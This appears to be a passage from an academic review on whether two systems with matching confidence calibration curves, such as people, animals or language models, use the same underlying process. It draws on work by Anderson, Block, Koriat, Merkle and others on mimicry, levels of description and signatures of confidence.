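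Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued with a proof that no such experiment could settle the matter. An experiment can test a form of representation only together with the processes that operate on it, and a suitable change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

1. In the original theory, a process $E$ encodes a stimulus $S$ as an inner state, a process $T$ transforms that state, and a process $D$ turns the result into a response. The response is $D(T(E(S)))$.
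2. Take a different kind of representation and a translation $f$ that gives every old state its own new state. A reverse translation, $f^{-1}$, must be computable.
3. Build the new theory's processes from the old ones: $E^* = f \circ E$, $T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}$ and $D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$, where $\circ$ means that the process on the right acts first.
4. Each $f^{-1}$ then undoes the $f$ before it, so

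$$D^*(T^*(E^*(S))) = D(T(E(S))).$$

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. This also holds for a longer chain of transformations. Because the steps correspond one to one, response times match too if each new step takes as long as the step it replaces. The probability and distance observers are an example, in which $f$ turns a distance into a probability and the cut-offs change to compensate.

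Anderson applied the argument to the tilted letters. In the picture theory, a grid of ones and zeros turns by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and the person then compares it with a stored letter. In the propositional theory, a list of statements describes the letter's lines and corners, and a number for its orientation changes by a small amount at each step. Both theories predict that a letter further from upright takes longer, and Anderson thought changing a number gradually was no more arbitrary than turning a picture gradually.

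Anderson still thought that theories of the mind could be tested. Evidence against one theory also counts against every theory that makes the same predictions, and he thought that no existing theory of imagery accounted for all the data. He also allowed that considerations other than the fit to behaviour might show whether the mind uses one format or several. Some experiments suggested that complexity slows people down when they match words but not when they match pictures. A theory with a single format could reproduce this only by assuming that the mind processes words more slowly than it could, which he called "outrageously inefficient".

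Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and that differences in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. One fallacy he listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. This assumption can fail for theories of confidence. An agent that registers only whether a topic is familiar has two inner states, while one that registers how strongly it retrieves an answer may have hundreds. No invertible function can connect two states to hundreds, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the first agent can always mimic the second.

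Timing is another weak point, because $T^*$, built according to the recipe, has to translate a state back, transform it and translate it again in the time $T$ takes for the transformation alone. Anderson answered that the mimicking system might run faster, since nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out, and that a simpler version of $T^*$ usually exists, as it does for the letters. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of picture theories, regarded "relative complexity evidence" as the main kind of evidence for choosing between computational theories. Such evidence shows which inputs take more processing, and it usually comes from response times. Its value depends on how well researchers know how long each operation takes, because a theorist who can set those times at will can make her theory fit almost any pattern of response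 times.

### Models that fit any choices and times

The danger of too much freedom is clearest in models of quick decisions, which psychologists have also extended to confidence. These models assume that evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* describes two successful ones. In the diffusion model, the evidence moves noisily up and down between two bounds, one for each response. In the linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), the evidence for each response rises without noise during a trial, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. The developers of each model have published scores of papers showing that it fits data.

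Both models also let the speed at which evidence builds up vary from trial to trial. In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved that if this variation can take any form, both models can exactly match any pattern of choices and response times.

A simple case of the LBA shows why. Suppose someone answers "up" after 0.5 seconds on 70% of trials and "down" after 0.8 seconds on the other 30%. An LBA with a threshold of 1 reproduces this behaviour exactly if the evidence for "up" grows at 2 units per second on 70% of trials, the evidence for "down" grows at 1.25 units per second on the rest, and the evidence for the other answer stays at 0 on each trial. Other rates would reproduce any other pattern of choices and response times.

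The idea that evidence builds up to a threshold therefore predicts very little by itself. According to Jones and Dzhafarov, the predictions come from assumptions about the shape of the variation, such as a normal distribution, which modellers had regarded as technical details. Modellers also commonly assume that a given change to the experiment affects only certain parts of the model. All but one of these assumptions turned out not to restrict the predictions either. The exception is the assumption that telling people to hurry or be careful leaves the growth rates unchanged, which Jones and Dzhafarov consider doubtful.

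Other modellers questioned the relevance of the result more than its mathematics. *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) calls the result unsurprising, since an infinitely flexible model can fit anything, which is why nobody had proposed one in more than half a century. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014), in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, objected that the unfalsifiable models contain little or no diffusion. In the standard diffusion model, most of the variation in response times comes from noise within each trial. The unfalsifiable versions remove that noise or make it negligible, so the variation comes from differences between trials, which the modeller can choose freely.

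As the critics rightly say, researchers test specific models, including their assumption of normal distributions, and data can refute these models. But a good fit supports all of a model's assumptions together, so anyone who wants to credit the build-up of evidence in particular needs independent grounds for the others. The cut-offs in the dots task raise the same problem. If a modeller is free to place them wherever they fit best, a model that calculates a probability and one that uses a distance can fit the same data.

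### What exactly is undecidable?

Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a theory when it is compatible with a rival as well. This can mean three quite different things.

| Claim | What must be the same | Possible example | What could still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| These data can't decide | Everything one design records | Probability and distance observers at a fixed noise level | A different behavioural experiment |
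| No behavioural data can decide | All behaviour, in every possible design | Picture and propositional theories of imagery | Evidence from inside the system |
| No data of any kind can decide | Everything anyone could observe, inside or out | Two theories that differ only in something unobservable | Only criteria such as simplicity |

A single design is enough to establish the weakest claim, that two models can produce the same confidence data. The second claim, that no behavioural experiment can distinguish them, requires showing that they agree in every such experiment, including those nobody has thought of yet. The observers in the dots task gave identical ratings when the noise was constant but different ratings when it varied. So even if a language model's calibration curve is compatible with both self-monitoring and the use of public cues, another test of its behaviour might still show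 which it relies on.

The second claim also does not imply the third. Two computer programs could give the same outputs at the same speed by different methods, and a programmer could tell them apart by reading the code. Anderson made an exception for decisive physiological evidence, although he doubted that any existed. The best-known findings of the time were that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones, but he pointed out that propositions about pictures might be stored on the right and propositions about words on the left.

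The strongest claim, often associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, is that every theory has rivals that fit all possible evidence equally well. If this is true, it applies to chemistry as much as to psychology. Chemists still believe in molecules even though some theory that nobody has formulated might fit the evidence as well, and the mere possibility of such a rival is no better reason to doubt an explanation of confidence.

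Even a better experiment can separate only the models that someone has compared. Varying the noise rules out an observer who uses distance alone, but not every observer who adjusts for noise by some rule of thumb. Adler and Ma fitted 75 models to their data and still wrote that they could not exclude every model that might count as Bayesian.

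## What does it take for two systems to use the same process?

The two observers in the dots task gave identical ratings as long as the noise stayed the same, although one used a probability and the other a distance. They used the same process if we describe it only as taking a noisy measurement, deriving a quantity from it and comparing that quantity with fixed cut-offs, but not if the description includes which quantity they derived. The claim that B arrives at its confidence in the same way as A is therefore neither true nor false until we specify how detailed the description should be.

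### Three levels of description

The best-known scheme for this comes from David Marr, who studied vision. Marr called his three levels computational, algorithmic and implementational (McClamrock, 1991, *Marr's Three Levels*). Applied to confidence, they separate three questions.

| Level | Question about confidence | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute? | The share of its past answers on this topic that were right |
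| Algorithmic | By which steps, and from what stored information? | It counts the right answers in a list and divides by the length of the list |
| Implementational | In what material? | Neurons, a chip, or a clerk with a notebook |

Zenon Pylyshyn drew a similar distinction between physical, syntactic and semantic levels, which he illustrates with a calculator in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998). If the printing is faint, the explanation is electrical or mechanical. If the calculator takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, but adds large and small numbers equally fast, the explanation is the method it uses. To prove that it computes logarithms, we have to refer to the numbers its symbols stand for.

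McClamrock finds the three-level scheme promising but misleading. One difficulty is that the steps of a process can be described in more or less detail. "Divide by the length of the list" is one step in the table above, but a clerk doing long division would need several.

Two imaginary agents show how systems can agree at one level and differ at the next. Both state, as their confidence, the share of their past answers that were right. The tallier keeps a list of all its results and counts them whenever it needs a number. The averager keeps only its current average $m$ and the number of answers so far. After answer $n$, with outcome $c_n$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it updates the average:

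$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \frac{c_n - m_{n-1}}{n}$$

Suppose the first four answers are right, wrong, right and right. The tallier counts three right answers out of four and gives 75%. The averager updates its number after each answer, from 100% to 50% to 67% to 75%. The two will always agree because they compute the same thing, but they use different steps. If we ask both to disregard the first answer, the tallier can give 67%, but the averager hasn't kept the information it needs to do so. But a clerk and a chip that both follow the averager's rule use the same steps and differ only in material.

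### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists call two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Strong equivalence also requires the same steps. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* defines strong equivalence by a correspondence $f$ between the states the two procedures pass through from input to output. Every intermediate state $S$ in one procedure must have exactly one counterpart $f(S)$ in the other, and if the first procedure leads from $S_1$ to $S_2$, the other must lead from $f(S_1)$ to $f(S_2)$. The tallier and the averager are only weakly equivalent, because the tallier goes through a series of counts when asked for a number, and nothing in the averager corresponds to those counts.

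Systems with the same calibration curve may not even be weakly equivalent, because weak equivalence concerns the answer to each question and a curve pools many questions. The two students who had identical curves in history and chemistry often gave different confidence reports on the same question. Agents A and B agreed on every question in the quiz, but only while nobody interfered with A's memory. To show that systems with matching curves share a process, we would have to show first that they agree on each question, then that they would still agree on other questions and under other conditions, and finally that they take the same steps.

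Some philosophers doubt that the last part matters. Owen Flanagan suggested that all functionally equivalent descriptions of a program that fit the evidence should count as genuine explanations of what it does, even if one ends by adding $n$ and another by adding $2n - n$. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* replies that the two descriptions make incompatible claims about the states the computer goes through, so they cannot both be true. This seems right for confidence too, since the tallier and the averager respond differently to a request to ignore old results.

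We also can't assume that people use the simplest procedure that would work. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw a list of one to six digits and then had to say whether a particular digit had been on it. They took longer with longer lists, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. They apparently kept searching to the end even after finding the digit.

Another of Pylyshyn's examples shows how little a regular pattern of output may reveal about the system that produces it. A box sends electrical pulses down a wire. A double spike usually comes before a single one, and the order reverses only after a certain longer signal. One could easily write a program with the same output, but it would explain almost nothing about the box. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box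 transmitted French, the pattern would disappear, even with the same wiring.

A calibration curve could be a regularity of this kind. If people's confidence depends on cues such as whether a city has a football team, as Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed, their curve partly reflects facts about German cities. A language model that had learned the same facts could therefore have a similar curve, even if it used a different process.

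### A machine that looks up every reply

Even if two systems behave alike in every possible situation, their inner processes may matter. The philosopher Ned Block defends this view about intelligence and calls it psychologism. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argues against defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. That definition is inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages with them. Block describes a machine that has this capacity but is not intelligent.

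1. Consider every typed conversation that would fit into an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of such conversations is enormous but finite.
2. A large team of programmers picks out all those in which one party's replies are sensible. To make them convincing, the team might imagine what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.
3. The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

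The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so it meets the definition. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers. He concludes that no capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence.

Block allows that intelligent beings may work in different ways. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He says that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism". So some processes rule out intelligence, but many different ones may produce it. If metacognition is similar, evidence that a language model does not share the human process would show that it doesn't monitor itself as people do, but it might still monitor itself in another way.

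### Is a confidence table a parallel case?

An agent could get its confidence from a table too. For each of the 1,000 quiz questions, an examiner could write down a confidence level based on how often the agent had answered it correctly before. An agent that read out these numbers could be very well calibrated without consulting its memory for the answers. It would also be easy to build, unlike Block's machine, which is a thought experiment.

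The parallel is imperfect because a table can also be part of self-monitoring. Agent A's rule for turning retrieval strength into confidence is a table with two entries, one for strong retrieval and one for weak. The important difference is that A looks up the state of its own memory, while the other agent looks up the question. Block says his machine lacks intelligence because its processing is extremely simple. Monitoring in Nelson and Narens's sense may need very little processing, as long as information about the object level reaches the meta level. But they also require the meta level to have a model of the object level, and two entries may not amount to one.

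Block stipulates that his machine would respond sensibly whatever the judge typed. The confidence table, like the outsider's table for agent C, would stay the same even if the agent forgot something. To match A in all conditions, it would need separate entries for different states of the agent's memory, and something would have to detect which state the memory was in.

Even a behaviourist, who holds that only behaviour matters, has no reason to treat A and the agent with the table as alike just because their curves match. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, thought that a robot that behaved in all essential ways like a speaker would understand language as much as a person does, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. But behaviourists usually count what a system would do as well as what it has done, and A and the agent with the table would respond differently to a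 loss of memory.

A common objection to Block is that his machine could not exist. He arbitrarily supposes that $10^{15}$ of an estimated $10^{30}$ grammatical 20-word sentences are meaningful. At 100 sentences an hour, there are $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case, so the machine need only be logically possible.

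Daniel Dennett proposed amending the definition so that a system is intelligent only if it produces its sensible replies without such an explosion in the resources it needs. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the amended definition includes a condition on inner processing. Block also thinks the condition is unclear. Some version of his machine may pass if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and people may fail if a system has to avoid it altogether.

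Block seems right about the definition, but physical limits still matter for evidence about real systems. At one byte each, confidence values for $10^{15}$ questions would fit into a petabyte, which a data centre can store, but working them out at one per second would take about 32 million years. A system that gives sensible confidence reports on a wide range of new questions must therefore compress, relying on something more general than a stored value for each question. But it could do this with a small table organised by topic, as B does.

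Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, can agree that Block's machine does not think, because nothing in it plays the role of a belief or a doubt. For them, uncertainty might be whatever state results from weak retrieval and makes an agent lower its confidence, check its answer or skip the question. A could have such a state whatever it is made of, while B lacks it because it uses only the topic. Functionalists still have to settle how many of the intermediate steps belong to the role.

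Block also has doubts about functionalism. He imagines a robot that looks and acts like you, but whose computer uses a description of your psychology to work out what you would say and then says it. He thinks it is far from obvious that the robot has thoughts of its own. If you would say you were 90% sure of an answer, so would the robot. Its stated confidence would match yours perfectly, but the number would come from a calculation about your memory and need not involve any monitoring of its own. A language model that had learned to predict how confident a human writer would sound could resemble this robot.

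### Two ideas of metacognition

Whether a process counts as metacognition also depends on what the word means. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers distinguishes two uses. Some researchers apply the word to any process that monitors and controls other cognitive processes, such as one that directs attention. Others reserve it for metarepresentation, which is representing one's own mental states as mental states, as in the thought "I'm not sure I remember this". Carruthers observes that studies of people generally concern metarepresentation. He urges researchers to drop the word "metacognition" and study the two abilities separately, since people and animals might skip a hard question without thinking about their own minds.

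Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, lists Carruthers among those who hold that metacognition requires mindreading, the ability to attribute mental states. She objects that a definition in terms of metarepresentation settles in advance a question that research should answer, and she prefers Nelson and Narens's broader definition, in terms of monitoring and control. Under the broader definition, metacognition can be conceptual, relying on beliefs about oneself and the task, or procedural, relying on feelings that depend largely on fluency, the speed and ease of processing. If an answer comes quickly, it feels right, and the person accepts it without needing to know why it feels right or to have any concept of knowledge.

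Whether children count as monitoring their memory can depend on whether monitoring requires metarepresentation. Paulus, Proust and Sodian (2013) taught pairs of animals and objects to children aged about three and a half, then showed them one member of each pair and asked them to choose its partner from four options. After each choice, the children rated their confidence on a scale of five smileys. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't, but eye tracking showed that they looked longer at the high-confidence smileys when they had chosen correctly. Proust would say that these children monitor their memory procedurally. Someone who requires metarepresentation would find no evidence of it in the looking times, or in the ratings, which might have provided some if they had tracked accuracy.

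The two definitions can even give opposite results. Suppose agent A has no concept of knowledge, and agent B reports 90% confidence on familiar topics because it believes it knows them well.

| Requirement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| An internal signal separates right answers from wrong ones (Cacioli) | Met | Met |
| Cues from its own processing guide its confidence (procedural metacognition) | Met | Not met |
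| It represents its own knowledge as knowledge (metarepresentation) | Not met | Met |

Because A and B had identical quiz results, those results could not show which kind of metacognition either of them has.

The dispute is partly about definitions, as Proust herself writes of Carruthers's disagreement with some researchers who study young children. But Carruthers also makes a testable prediction. If monitoring and metarepresentation are separate abilities, people who have difficulty with metarepresentation, as many autistic people do, should still skip questions at the right times, provided that their attention and working memory are intact. Their reports of their own uncertainty should match their performance less well. Carruthers knew of no study that had tested this.

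### How people judge their own memory

The argument from matching curves usually treats people as the standard, which invites the assumption that they can inspect what they know. *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) questions this assumption for judgements of learning, in which someone who has just studied a pair of words estimates the chance that she will later recall the second word when she sees the first. On the direct-access view, she detects how strong the memory is and turns that strength into a probability. Koriat defends a cue-utilisation view, on which she infers the probability from cues that tend to go with good recall, so her judgements are accurate only if those cues predict her recall.

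Koriat divides the cues into three classes. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as how closely the two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of study, such as how often the learner has seen the pair. Mnemonic cues come from the learner's own processing, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. Most intrinsic and extrinsic cues are public, while mnemonic cues are private. Koriat cites studies in which one person's judgements moderately predicted another's recall, as we would expect if both relied on the same features of the words.

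In his first experiment, 16 students studied a list of 50 word pairs, predicted their recall of each pair and took a test, then repeated all of this with the same list. Their recall rose by 30 percentage points but their predictions rose by only 16, so their underconfidence grew from about 5 points to about 18. Yet their predictions better distinguished the pairs they would recall from those they would not, and the correlation between prediction and recall rose from 0.58 to 0.67.

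Koriat argues that if the students had direct access to the strength of their memories, their predictions should have risen as much as their recall. The evidence is not conclusive, because another 16 students, who got a new list in the second round, also became more underconfident and better at telling the pairs apart. Practice with the task may therefore explain some of the change. A defender of direct access could also say that the students detected the strength correctly but didn't know what percentage to attach to it.

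That defence works less well for an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan (1997), which Koriat describes. Participants studied word pairs until they had recalled each related pair correctly twice and each unrelated pair correctly eight times. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, but had predicted the opposite. Attaching the wrong percentages to memory strength could make all the predictions too high or too low, but it could not reverse their order. The participants seem to have given too much weight to the relation between the words and too little to the extra study. Defenders of direct access can still point out that later recall depends on more than the strength of a memory at the time of the judgement.

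Ease of retrieval can also mislead people. Koriat reports that people who had seen the answers to general-knowledge questions beforehand retrieved them faster, which may be why they were also more confident in them. But ease is often a good guide. Koriat (2008) challenges the saying "easy come, easy go" and argues that people remember better what they learned easily. The same cue can also affect confidence in different ways. *Knowing by Doing* (Koriat, 2015) reviews evidence that people are less confident about an item if it demands more effort, but more confident if they put in more effort to reach a goal of their own.

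A person who relies on the ease of retrieval is still using information about her own processing, which counts as metacognition on the accounts of Nelson and Narens and of Proust. But if Koriat is right, a confidence curve that matches hers would not show that an animal or a language model has direct access to its own knowledge, because she may not have such access either.

It would also be unclear which human process the match was evidence for. When Koriat's students studied the same list again, their predictions depended less on how difficult other people had judged the pairs to be. He infers from this that they had begun to rely less on features of the words and more on mnemonic cues. If he is right, the same student judged the same pairs in different ways within a single experiment.

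## Do the shape of a curve and its errors reveal how confidence is computed?

Teachers who suspect two students of copying compare their wrong answers, because students who know the material will give the same right answers but are unlikely to make the same odd mistakes independently. A defender of the inference from matching curves could argue similarly. Suppose systems A and B are equally accurate at each level of confidence and overconfident on the same kinds of question. They might have become accurate in different ways, but their shared errors would suggest a shared process.

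The strength of this argument depends on how many other processes would produce the same errors. The best-known error pattern is the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) reported that on general-knowledge questions with two options, overconfidence changed to underconfidence at about 75% correct. According to Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, psychologists often treated the effect as the main finding of calibration research, and several well-known theories of how people think relied mainly on it.

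### What random error does to a curve

Two older lines of research seemed to contradict each other. In experiments on how people revise their opinions, researchers grouped cases by their objective probability and looked at people's estimates, which seemed too cautious. In calibration experiments, they grouped answers by stated confidence and looked at the share that were right, and people seemed overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by changing how they analysed it. They reproduced both effects with a model in which random error disturbs a person's true judgement before she reports it.

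For example, someone might answer 300 questions with an accurate sense of her chances on each. On 100 she is guessing, on 100 she has a 75% chance of being right, and on 100 she is sure to be right. But her confidence reports are unreliable. In each group of 100, she reports the correct level 60 times and each of the other two levels 20 times. The table shows the number of answers, with the number correct in brackets.

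| Real chance | Says 50% | Says 75% | Says 100% | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 (30) | 20 (10) | 20 (10) | 65% |
| 75% | 20 (15) | 60 (45) | 20 (15) | 75% |
| 100% | 20 (20) | 20 (20) | 60 (60) | 85% |
| **Share right** | 65% | 75% | 85% | |

The same 300 answers show overconfidence or underconfidence depending on how we group them. A calibration curve groups them by the confidence she reports, and by that grouping she is overconfident at the top of the scale, because she is right only 85% of the time when she says 100%. If we instead group them by her real chance of being right, she is underconfident on the questions where that chance is 100%, because her average reported confidence on them is 85%.

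The rows also show a hard-easy effect. A hard test made from the first row would show 65% confidence and 50% right answers, or 15 points of overconfidence. An easy test made from the last row would show 15 points of underconfidence. The switch from overconfidence to underconfidence would come at 75%, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found. Yet her judgement has no bias, and over all 300 questions her average confidence equals her accuracy. The effect arises because an error at either end of the scale can go in only one direction.

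Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, shows how little it takes to produce the effect. Let $d$ be the share of right answers on a test and $f$ the average confidence, so that overconfidence is $f - d$. A person who takes many tests shows a hard-easy effect if overconfidence tends to fall as $d$ rises, that is, if the covariance of the two is negative:

$$\text{cov}(d,\, f - d) = \text{cov}(d, f) - \text{var}(d) < 0$$

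This is always true if average confidence varies less from test to test than the share of right answers does. It is also true of both the worst and the best judges. A student who clicks through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes gives confidence reports unrelated to the questions, so the first term is zero and the effect appears.

A judge at the other extreme always states her exact chance of being right. Suppose she takes many 20-question tests and has a 75% chance of getting each question right. Her confidence is always 75%, but luck alone makes her share of right answers vary by about ten points from test to test. She looks ten points overconfident when she gets 13 right and ten points underconfident when she gets 17 right.

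Merkle also considers judges between these extremes, using a model that adds random error to well-calibrated inner judgements. For a realistic mix of two-option questions, the effect is certain to appear when the error variance is below 0.145. Earlier estimates from real data put the variance between 0.015 and 0.03. Merkle concludes that we can't infer from the effect how good a judge is or how she arrives at her confidence.

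His proof concerns whether the hard-easy effect is present, not how large it is. An animal or a language model that reported its confidence with some random error would very probably show the effect, whatever process it used. Finding an effect of the same size in two systems would also be weak evidence that they compute confidence the same way, because the size also depends on the mix of questions and the amount of error.

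### Does a real bias remain?

Not everyone accepted that the errors were artefacts. Griffin and Tversky argued in 1992 that people seemed well calibrated on representative questions, such as the pairs of German cities described earlier, only because those questions were easy. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and colleagues answered both the psychological and the methodological doubts about overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues list that paper among a burst of studies that found overconfidence on difficult questions and seemed to show that it was real.

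Another objection is that the random-error account does not answer the question psychologists were asking, which was why people who say they are certain are so often wrong. Someone who relies on the woman in the example when she says 100% will get a wrong answer 15% of the time, whatever the cause. This is a good reason to keep calling her reports overconfident, but it does not show that her thinking is biased.

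Juslin and colleagues reviewed the studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions. They corrected for the ends of the scale and for chance variation in accuracy, which also changes the overconfidence score, as it does for Merkle's perfect judge. The hard-easy effect then almost disappeared, and they found very little support for a bias in how people process information. People were still more overconfident on selected questions than on representative ones, and the difference in difficulty did not explain this. They also pointed out that a bias would have to be odd to explain the hard-easy effect. If people are overconfident because they search their memory for evidence that supports their answer, they would apparently have to start searching for evidence against it once a task became easy enough that they got more than 75% right.

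A model with random error fits almost 40,000 responses from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory nearly perfectly. But Merkle reports that the same model can mimic data from models with a systematic bias, such as one in which people give too little weight to the option they rejected. He also thinks that the published estimates of random error probably include some bias. So neither the model's good fit nor the hard-easy effect shows whether people are biased. Merkle says researchers need experiments that change how much attention people give the rejected option to find out whether they neglect it.

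The comparison with copying therefore holds only for errors that few other processes would produce. A teacher has little reason to suspect copying when two students both do worse on the harder questions. It would be more informative if monkeys and people shared a confidence illusion, in which a particular change to the display raises confidence but not accuracy.

### The folded X

Some researchers have looked for patterns that would appear only if confidence were a calculated probability of being right. Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016) derived several such patterns from a mathematical model, and the most widely used is the folded X. As the stimulus gets clearer, confidence rises on right answers and falls on errors, so a plot of confidence against clarity has two lines that start at the same point and move apart, like an X folded down the middle.

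The dots task shows why confidence in errors falls as the drift gets stronger. If the dots drift upward, the observer makes an error only when noise pushes her measurement below zero. Noise can easily push it well below zero when the drift is weak, making her confident in her error, but it rarely does so when the drift is strong, so her confidence in an error is then usually low.

The table shows averages for three strengths of drift when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The second column gives the distance of the measurement from zero. The third gives the calculated probability of being right for an observer who doesn't know the drift's strength on a given trial and considers a wide range of strengths equally likely. The last column gives that probability for an observer who knows the strength.

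| Strength of drift | Distance from zero | Probability, strength unknown | Probability, strength known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.29 if right, 0.53 if wrong | 84% if right, 68% if wrong | 87% if right, 71% if wrong |
| 2 | 2.06 if right, 0.37 if wrong | 93% if right, 64% if wrong | 98% if right, 75% if wrong |

The third column has the folded X, and it starts at 75%, the value that the theory predicts for a stimulus that favours neither answer. But the second column has the same shape, although its observer bases her confidence only on distance and uses no probabilities. A folded X therefore does not by itself show that someone calculates her chance of being right.

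The folded X isn't necessary either. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, give the example of a driver in heavy rain trying to tell whether a traffic light is red or green. She may be unsure because the colour looks ambiguous, but also because she can see that it is raining hard. An observer with reliable information about how clear a stimulus is should use it, and her confidence will then rise with clarity on both right answers and errors, as in the last column. Both observers who calculate a probability do so correctly, but only the one with less information shows the folded X. In their simulations, using information about clarity never made confidence a worse guide to accuracy, and made it a better one when the information was good.

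The starting point of 75% is even less dependable. A correctly calculated probability starts there only when the stimuli vary continuously over a wide range. The experiments that relied on the folded X typically used a few fixed levels of difficulty, which give a different starting value.

Rausch and Zehetleitner also describe a result from a separate 2018 paper by Adler and Ma on the limitations of these signatures. Confidence on errors need not fall if the stimulus makes one answer likely but not certain. Suppose patterns that tilt to the left usually belong to category 1 but sometimes to category 2. An observer who clearly sees a strong leftward tilt will answer "category 1" with high confidence, and sometimes she will be wrong because the pattern belongs to category 2. Her confidence on such errors can rise with the tilt.

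Neuroscientists have used the folded X to identify brain activity that represents confidence. Rausch and Zehetleitner advise against this because the pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that the activity represents a probability.

### A two-number substitute for the exact probability

Even a near-perfect match between confidence and the exact probability of being right would not show how people compute confidence. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* (Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender, 2024) starts from the diffusion model of quick decisions, in which the chance of being right depends on how much evidence has accumulated and how long that took. Ten units of evidence in one second suggest an easier decision than ten units in two seconds. To know the exact chance, a person would have to learn it separately for every combination of evidence and time, which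 would take far too long.

Le Denmat and colleagues propose that people learn only two numbers. If $e$ is the accumulated evidence for the chosen answer and $t$ the time taken, then

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha e + \beta)/\sqrt{t}}}$$

In the formula, $e$ is the mathematical constant, $\alpha$ is how far the person trusts the evidence, and $\beta$ is a general tendency towards high or low confidence. With one unit of noise, an $\alpha$ of 1.7 and a $\beta$ of 0, one unit of evidence gives a confidence of 85% after one second and 70% after four, compared with exact values of 84% and 69%.

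When fitted to data from 100 simulated participants, the formula produced confidence values that correlated at 0.99 with the exact probability of being right. It also reproduced the signatures, including the folded X. An experimenter who looked only for these patterns could not tell whether someone had learned two numbers or the whole map.

An experiment with false feedback is more informative. Participants practised three perceptual tasks and, after every 24 trials, received made-up feedback on how they had done compared with a reference group. In a later phase without feedback, those who had received positive feedback on a task were more confident on it, but no faster or more accurate. The formula describes this as a change in only $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A model in which confidence is always the exact probability of being correct, given the evidence and the time, has no obvious way to explain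 such a change. Its defenders could still argue that the feedback gave participants false beliefs about their ability, and that they calculated correctly from those beliefs.

### Comparing models on individual trials

A more direct method is to compare how well several complete models predict each person's answers and confidence ratings, trial by trial. Adler and Ma did this in their experiment with tilted patterns of varying clarity. Their 11 participants did two tasks. In the first, one category tilted mostly to the left and the other mostly to the right. In the second, both categories centred on the horizontal, but one varied more widely than the other. The best cut-off between the narrow and wide categories depends on how noisy the measurement is, so even the choice of category requires an estimate of the noise. Participants gave the category and a confidence rating from 1 to 4 with a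 single button press.

Adler and Ma scored the models by how well they predicted trials not used to fit them, and treated a difference of more than 5 points as very strong evidence. A model that calculates the probability of each category beat a model that ignores the noise by 2,265 points, summed over the participants. They also tested two rules of thumb in which the observer moves her cut-offs as the noise increases, using a simple linear or quadratic formula, and never calculates a probability. These rules beat an improved version of the probability model by 1,398 and 1,167 points. The probability model did better when the observer could have mistaken beliefs about the categories, but the quadratic rule still beat it by 768 points.

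*Suprathreshold perceptual decisions constrain models of confidence* (Locke, Landy and Mamassian, 2022) included a third kind of model, in which people judge difficulty from visible features of the display. The 16 participants saw clouds of two or five dots, with three levels of spread, and judged whether the centre of the distribution that generated the dots was left or right of the middle of the screen. After every two judgements, they said which one they were more confident about. They were right on 95% of the judgements they chose and 85% of the others, so they had some insight into their accuracy.

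| Kind of model | What confidence uses | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Visible features | A weighted sum of the cloud's position, number of dots and spread | 7 |
| Scaled distance | Distance of the measurement from the middle, divided by its uncertainty | 7 |
| Probability | Calculated chance of being right | 2 |

The split probably reflects real differences between people. When Locke and colleagues generated artificial data from each of their 12 models, the fitting procedure identified the right one 92% of the time on average. But none of the models is likely to be complete. Because of a programming error, many participants saw the same displays in more than one session, sometimes as many as five times. Of the 15 whose repeats could be analysed, 14 gave more consistent confidence judgements than their best model predicted.

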